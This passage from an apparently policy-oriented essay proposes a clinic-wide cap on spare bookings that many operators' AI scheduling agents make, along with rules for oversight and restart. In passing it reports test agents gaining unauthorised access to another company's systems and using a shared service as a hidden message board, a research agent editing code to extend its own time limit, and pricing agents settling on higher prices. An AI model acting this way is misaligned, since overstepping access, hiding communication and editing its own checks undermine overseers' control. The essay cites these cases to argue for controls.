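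This threshold can still cover some accumulated harm. A guide by the vendor Standard Intelligence gives the example of a medical system whose wrong analysis delays treatment for several patients. All of that harm comes from one provider's system. If a hundred providers' systems each delayed one patient slightly, no provider would have an obvious incident to report.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. They must also assess "systemic risks", which the Act defines partly by a model's reach, so the term could include many small harms. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological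 and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but the code leaves them to identify cumulative harms such as overloaded clinics themselves.

In early December 2026, the US Congress was considering three main bills on advanced AI, none of them yet law. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have helped to create a weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's proposal uses the same two figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

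If an hour of a clinician's time is worth $200, the 3,000 hours wasted each day at the invented clinic cost $600,000. The loss would pass $1 billion after about four and a half years but still fall outside the July definition, because it would come from millions of separate bookings, and making an appointment isn't a crime.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with the other two bills. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors also promise incident reporting in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman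 Sara Jacobs, 2026), but give no threshold for it.

Testing a model before release can't show how many people will use it to book at one clinic. The liability rule might help if an agent went against its user's wishes, but the clinic's patients asked for the spare bookings.

Lawmakers have good reason to focus on disasters. Lowering their reporting thresholds would be a poor way to protect clinics, because regulators would receive thousands of reports about harmless bookings and still have to add them up. A limit at the clinic itself would be simpler and faster.

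### Why users can't do the counting

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that companies often treat the user as an agent's safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to do the job. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they identify four requirements for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it, and intervention in time. Someone who can pause an agent also needs to be able to tell when to do so.

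A user may have full control of a scheduling agent and still be unable to protect the clinic, because giving up all four spare bookings would save only one of the 3,000 hours lost each day.

Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share oversight, and to give the people responsible enough time and authority. That would help with the failures they studied, in which an agent does something other than what its user wanted. At the clinic, however, every agent does what its user wanted, and oversight also has to involve the clinic itself, which neither built nor deployed the agents.

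Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that interactions between agents can cause failures beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls. They distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. If several operators' agents use the clinic, they are in an open environment until someone sets common rules, which the clinic can do through its booking terms.

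### Agent identifiers and shared logs

To apply rules to operators, the clinic has to know whose agent is making a request. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, and linking it to an accountable person, department or supervising agent. It also recommends that each organisation keep a central list of its agents. Current identity systems work poorly when one agent serves several people or creates other agents to help it.

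The clinic needs less than this. It can measure the total without any identifiers, because every booking and cancellation passes through its own system. It needs to know which operator is responsible for a request only when it divides the allowance among operators or asks one of them for an explanation. Even then, it doesn't need to know which of the operator's agents sent the request.

Shared logs can hold much more detail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes a record that runs from the original data through each decision to its effects, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. An investigator could use such a record to trace a mistake, but counting late cancellations would not require that much detail.

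Singh (2026) warns about relying on more records in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*. Agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's security staff had noticed the agents using a shared software service as a message board. The staff who led a later response to problems with that service didn't know this. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the breach, received more than a thousand transcripts and used AI to analyse them, but found the results hard to verify in the time it had.

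A short log would be enough for the clinic. Each entry could record the patient, the reason for the visit, the appointment time, the operator, and whether the slot was used, released early or cancelled late.

### Setting a limit for the whole clinic

Suppose the clinic decides it can lose 5% of its 6,400 clinician hours a day to spare bookings. This is more generous than the 1% in the earlier agreement with a single operator, but it now covers every operator. The daily limit is

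6,400 × 0.05 = 320 hours, or 320 × 4 = 1,280 late cancellations.

Divided among 3,000 agents, that is about 0.43 cancellations each. The lowest limit that lets every agent cancel at all is one each, which would allow 3,000 cancellations a day. These would waste 750 hours, or 11.7% of capacity, more than twice what the clinic accepts.

A weekly limit of three per agent comes closer to what the clinic can tolerate, allowing 9,000 a week against a tolerable 8,960. But if every agent used all three on the same Monday, the clinic would lose 2,250 hours, or 35% of that day. The limit also allows twice as much waste if the number of agents doubles.

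Separate limits for each operator have the same weakness. If three operators each keep their own agents within 5%, together they can waste 960 hours, or 15%, and each can truthfully report that it complied. They could agree to take a third of the limit each, but they would have to divide it again whenever another operator joined. The clinic therefore needs a single limit on the total, and the simplest place to keep the count is its own booking system.

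### Deciding what to count

Even before agents existed, clinics had to absorb late cancellations from patients who fell ill. The limit should therefore cover spare bookings but not a patient's only appointment. The clinic can tell them apart by grouping bookings by patient and medical need. The first booking in each group is an ordinary appointment, and any other live booking in the group is spare.

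The same test applies to split tasks. It follows the courts' question of whether an action would be worth taking without the others, since a patient who keeps the first appointment has no use for the second. The test still works if a patient uses two assistants from different companies, because both must give the clinic the patient's name. A patient with a bad knee and a rash has two needs and so can have two ordinary appointments.

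When an agent requests a spare booking, the system deducts 15 minutes from that day's allowance. If the patient uses the slot, or the agent releases it while the clinic can still fill it, the system adds the 15 minutes back. A late cancellation leaves the deduction in place. Late cancellations of spare bookings therefore can't exceed 1,280, even if thousands of agents send requests in the same minute. Agents that cancel early can also make more spare bookings from the same allowance.

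The counter has to be kept where agents can't change it. Passi and Singh describe a research agent, built by Sakana AI, that ran past a time limit during testing and tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

A clinic-wide total can hide an overloaded department. If dermatology has 160 clinician hours a day, 1,280 spare bookings would take twice that time. The 5% limit should therefore also apply to each department. For dermatology, that is 8 hours a day, or 32 late cancellations.

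### Dividing the allowance among operators

Allocating spare bookings first come, first served is easiest, but it rewards the operator with the fastest agents. Suppose three operators, A, B and C, run 1,500, 1,000 and 500 of the agents. Equal shares would give each operator about 427 spare bookings, so each of C's users would get three times as many as each of A's. Shares proportional to the number of agents would be 640, 427 and 213, but an operator could then get more by registering agents that nobody uses.

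The clinic could instead base the shares on how many appointments each operator's users attended in the previous month. This is harder to fake, because a patient has to turn up. If the clinic keeps 10% of the allowance (128 bookings) for new operators and the attendance shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, A and B get 461 bookings each and C gets 230.

A and B get the same amount, although A has more agents, because their users attended the same number of appointments. Some people will think this is unfair to A's users. The clinic can change the shares without putting more of its time at risk, because the total stays the same.

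### Warning, refusal and restart

A warning should come early enough for someone to act before the allowance runs out. If requests arrive at 1,000 an hour and staff need 15 minutes to respond, another 250 will arrive in the meantime, so the warning level for an allowance of 1,280 should be 1,030. If staff need an hour, it should be 280, which the clinic would reach on most mornings.

When the count reaches the warning level, the clinic notifies the operators, and their agents start asking users whether they need a spare booking. Staff check that the count is right. When it reaches 1,280, the system automatically refuses further spare bookings and offers a place on a waiting list, which takes up no clinician time. Ordinary appointments continue, and the system doesn't cancel bookings it has already accepted.

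If agents still ask for 12,000 spare bookings a day and release none early, the system will refuse 10,720. The clinic will get back 2,680 hours a day, but that time helps patients only if others book the slots. Some users will lose a convenience they value, and those with unpredictable shifts will miss it most.

The approval could last 30 days and expire on the same terms as the single-operator version. Renewal could also include a check on whether patients are waiting longer. The limit should scale with the clinic's capacity. On a holiday with only 4,000 clinician hours, a 5% limit is 200 hours, or 800 late cancellations.

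The clinic needs the power to refuse any operator's requests without asking that operator first. Each operator should be able to stop its own agents everywhere, and each user their own agent. Under this arrangement, only the operator can stop its agents at other clinics. Giving a health authority that power would probably require a new law.

If the counter fails, the system should refuse spare bookings until the counter works again. IMDA similarly advises denying actions by default when an approval system is down.

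Restarting agents should be harder than stopping them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed the tests, and the agents then set up another message board. Singh argues that a safety team should review the findings from every group involved before work resumes, and should be able to require further changes. For the clinic, a named manager could decide whether to restart the agents after seeing the clinic's count and the operator's explanation, and record the reasons. Fixing one bug shouldn't be enough for an operator to restart its agents there.

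### Which choices rest on evidence

Nobody has tested this design as a whole. Some parts follow from arithmetic or from experience in other fields, and others are judgements.

| Design choice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| One limit for all operators | Arithmetic: separate 5% limits add up to 15% |
| Automatic refusal at the limit | Indirect evidence: in the Chesapeake, sewage plants with enforceable permits did much better than farms without them |
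| Deducting before the booking | Simulations of shared budgets for agents, though none involved clinics |
| A limit for each department | Experience: the *Yahey* judgment describes regional averages that hid local losses |
| Explanation before any penalty | Evidence from the audit of wrongly targeted cash seizures |
| Separate approval to restart | One incident at OpenAI, plus inference |
| The clinic keeps the count | Inference: it already receives every request |
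| Grouping by patient and need | Inference from court tests for split projects |
| Shares based on attendance | Inference, and a judgement about fairness |
| 5% limit, 10% for newcomers, 30-day expiry | Figures invented for the example |

The grouping rule is probably the least certain part of the design, because it depends on agents and patients describing medical needs accurately. A clinic could test the rule for a month without refusing anyone, and have staff check a sample of the bookings classed as spare.

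### Objections and limits

**Privacy.** A booking at a clinic can reveal that someone is ill, so operators shouldn't pool their users' records. They don't need to, because the clinic already has the bookings and can send each operator only that operator's remaining allowance. The clinic would learn which company's assistant each patient uses, which it may not know today, but it could delete that link after each renewal and keep only the daily totals.

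Many operators are competitors, and competition law generally restricts agreements between competitors to divide up customers or limit supply. If operators met to divide up a clinic's appointments, that could look like such an agreement. Detailed shared logs might also help them coordinate in other ways. IMDA notes that pricing agents from different organisations could observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude.

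Having the clinic set the rules itself, apply them to every operator and show each one only its own share is probably safer. A booking platform that ran the system and also sold its own agent would have a reason to favour that agent. Basing shares on past attendance still favours established companies, and reserving 128 bookings for newcomers only partly makes up for that.

**False alarms.** Unlike the overall limit, a search for unusual operators requires the clinic to decide whether anyone behaved badly, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 300 operators use the clinic and their daily cancellations follow a normal distribution. An alert at two standard deviations above an operator's average would wrongly flag about seven operators a day. At three standard deviations, it would flag about three a week, few enough for staff to look into. A flu outbreak could set off many more alerts. Staff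 should therefore treat an alert as a reason to ask questions, and they should be able to correct the count when the system mistakes two medical needs for one.

**New identities.** All newcomers share the same 128 bookings, so an operator that registered as ten companies would take bookings from real newcomers without raising the total. A rule on common control like the EU's would catch the simpler cases.

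Agents that pretend to be people are harder to deal with. Some can operate a web browser just as a person does, so the clinic may not be able to tell the difference. It could apply the limit to every spare booking, whoever makes it. That would still cap the total, but people who book for themselves would face a restriction that agents made necessary.

Most of the cost of counting across operators comes from changing the booking software, connecting operators to it and paying staff to handle exceptions. A clinic that gets back thousands of hours could easily justify that. A small practice with 40 clinician hours a day has a limit of only eight late cancellations, and would need its software supplier to provide the counter. Volunteers have even less to spend, so the platforms they use would have to do the counting for them. GitHub's cap on open pull requests is a start, although it counts each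 user separately.

This design needs something to count, and some harms have no obvious unit. Reid and colleagues discuss how agents erode the assumption that a person is on the other side of an interaction. Each undisclosed agent in a support forum may weaken that assumption a little, but nobody can say how much one message reduces trust or how much loss of trust a forum can withstand.

The moderators could count messages, but a hundred helpful ones might do less damage than a single fake story about an illness. They could survey members every few months instead, but that would catch the loss only after it had happened. For a harm like this, a rule about single actions is probably better than a running total. The forum could require every agent to identify itself, and moderators could enforce that without knowing how many agents there are.
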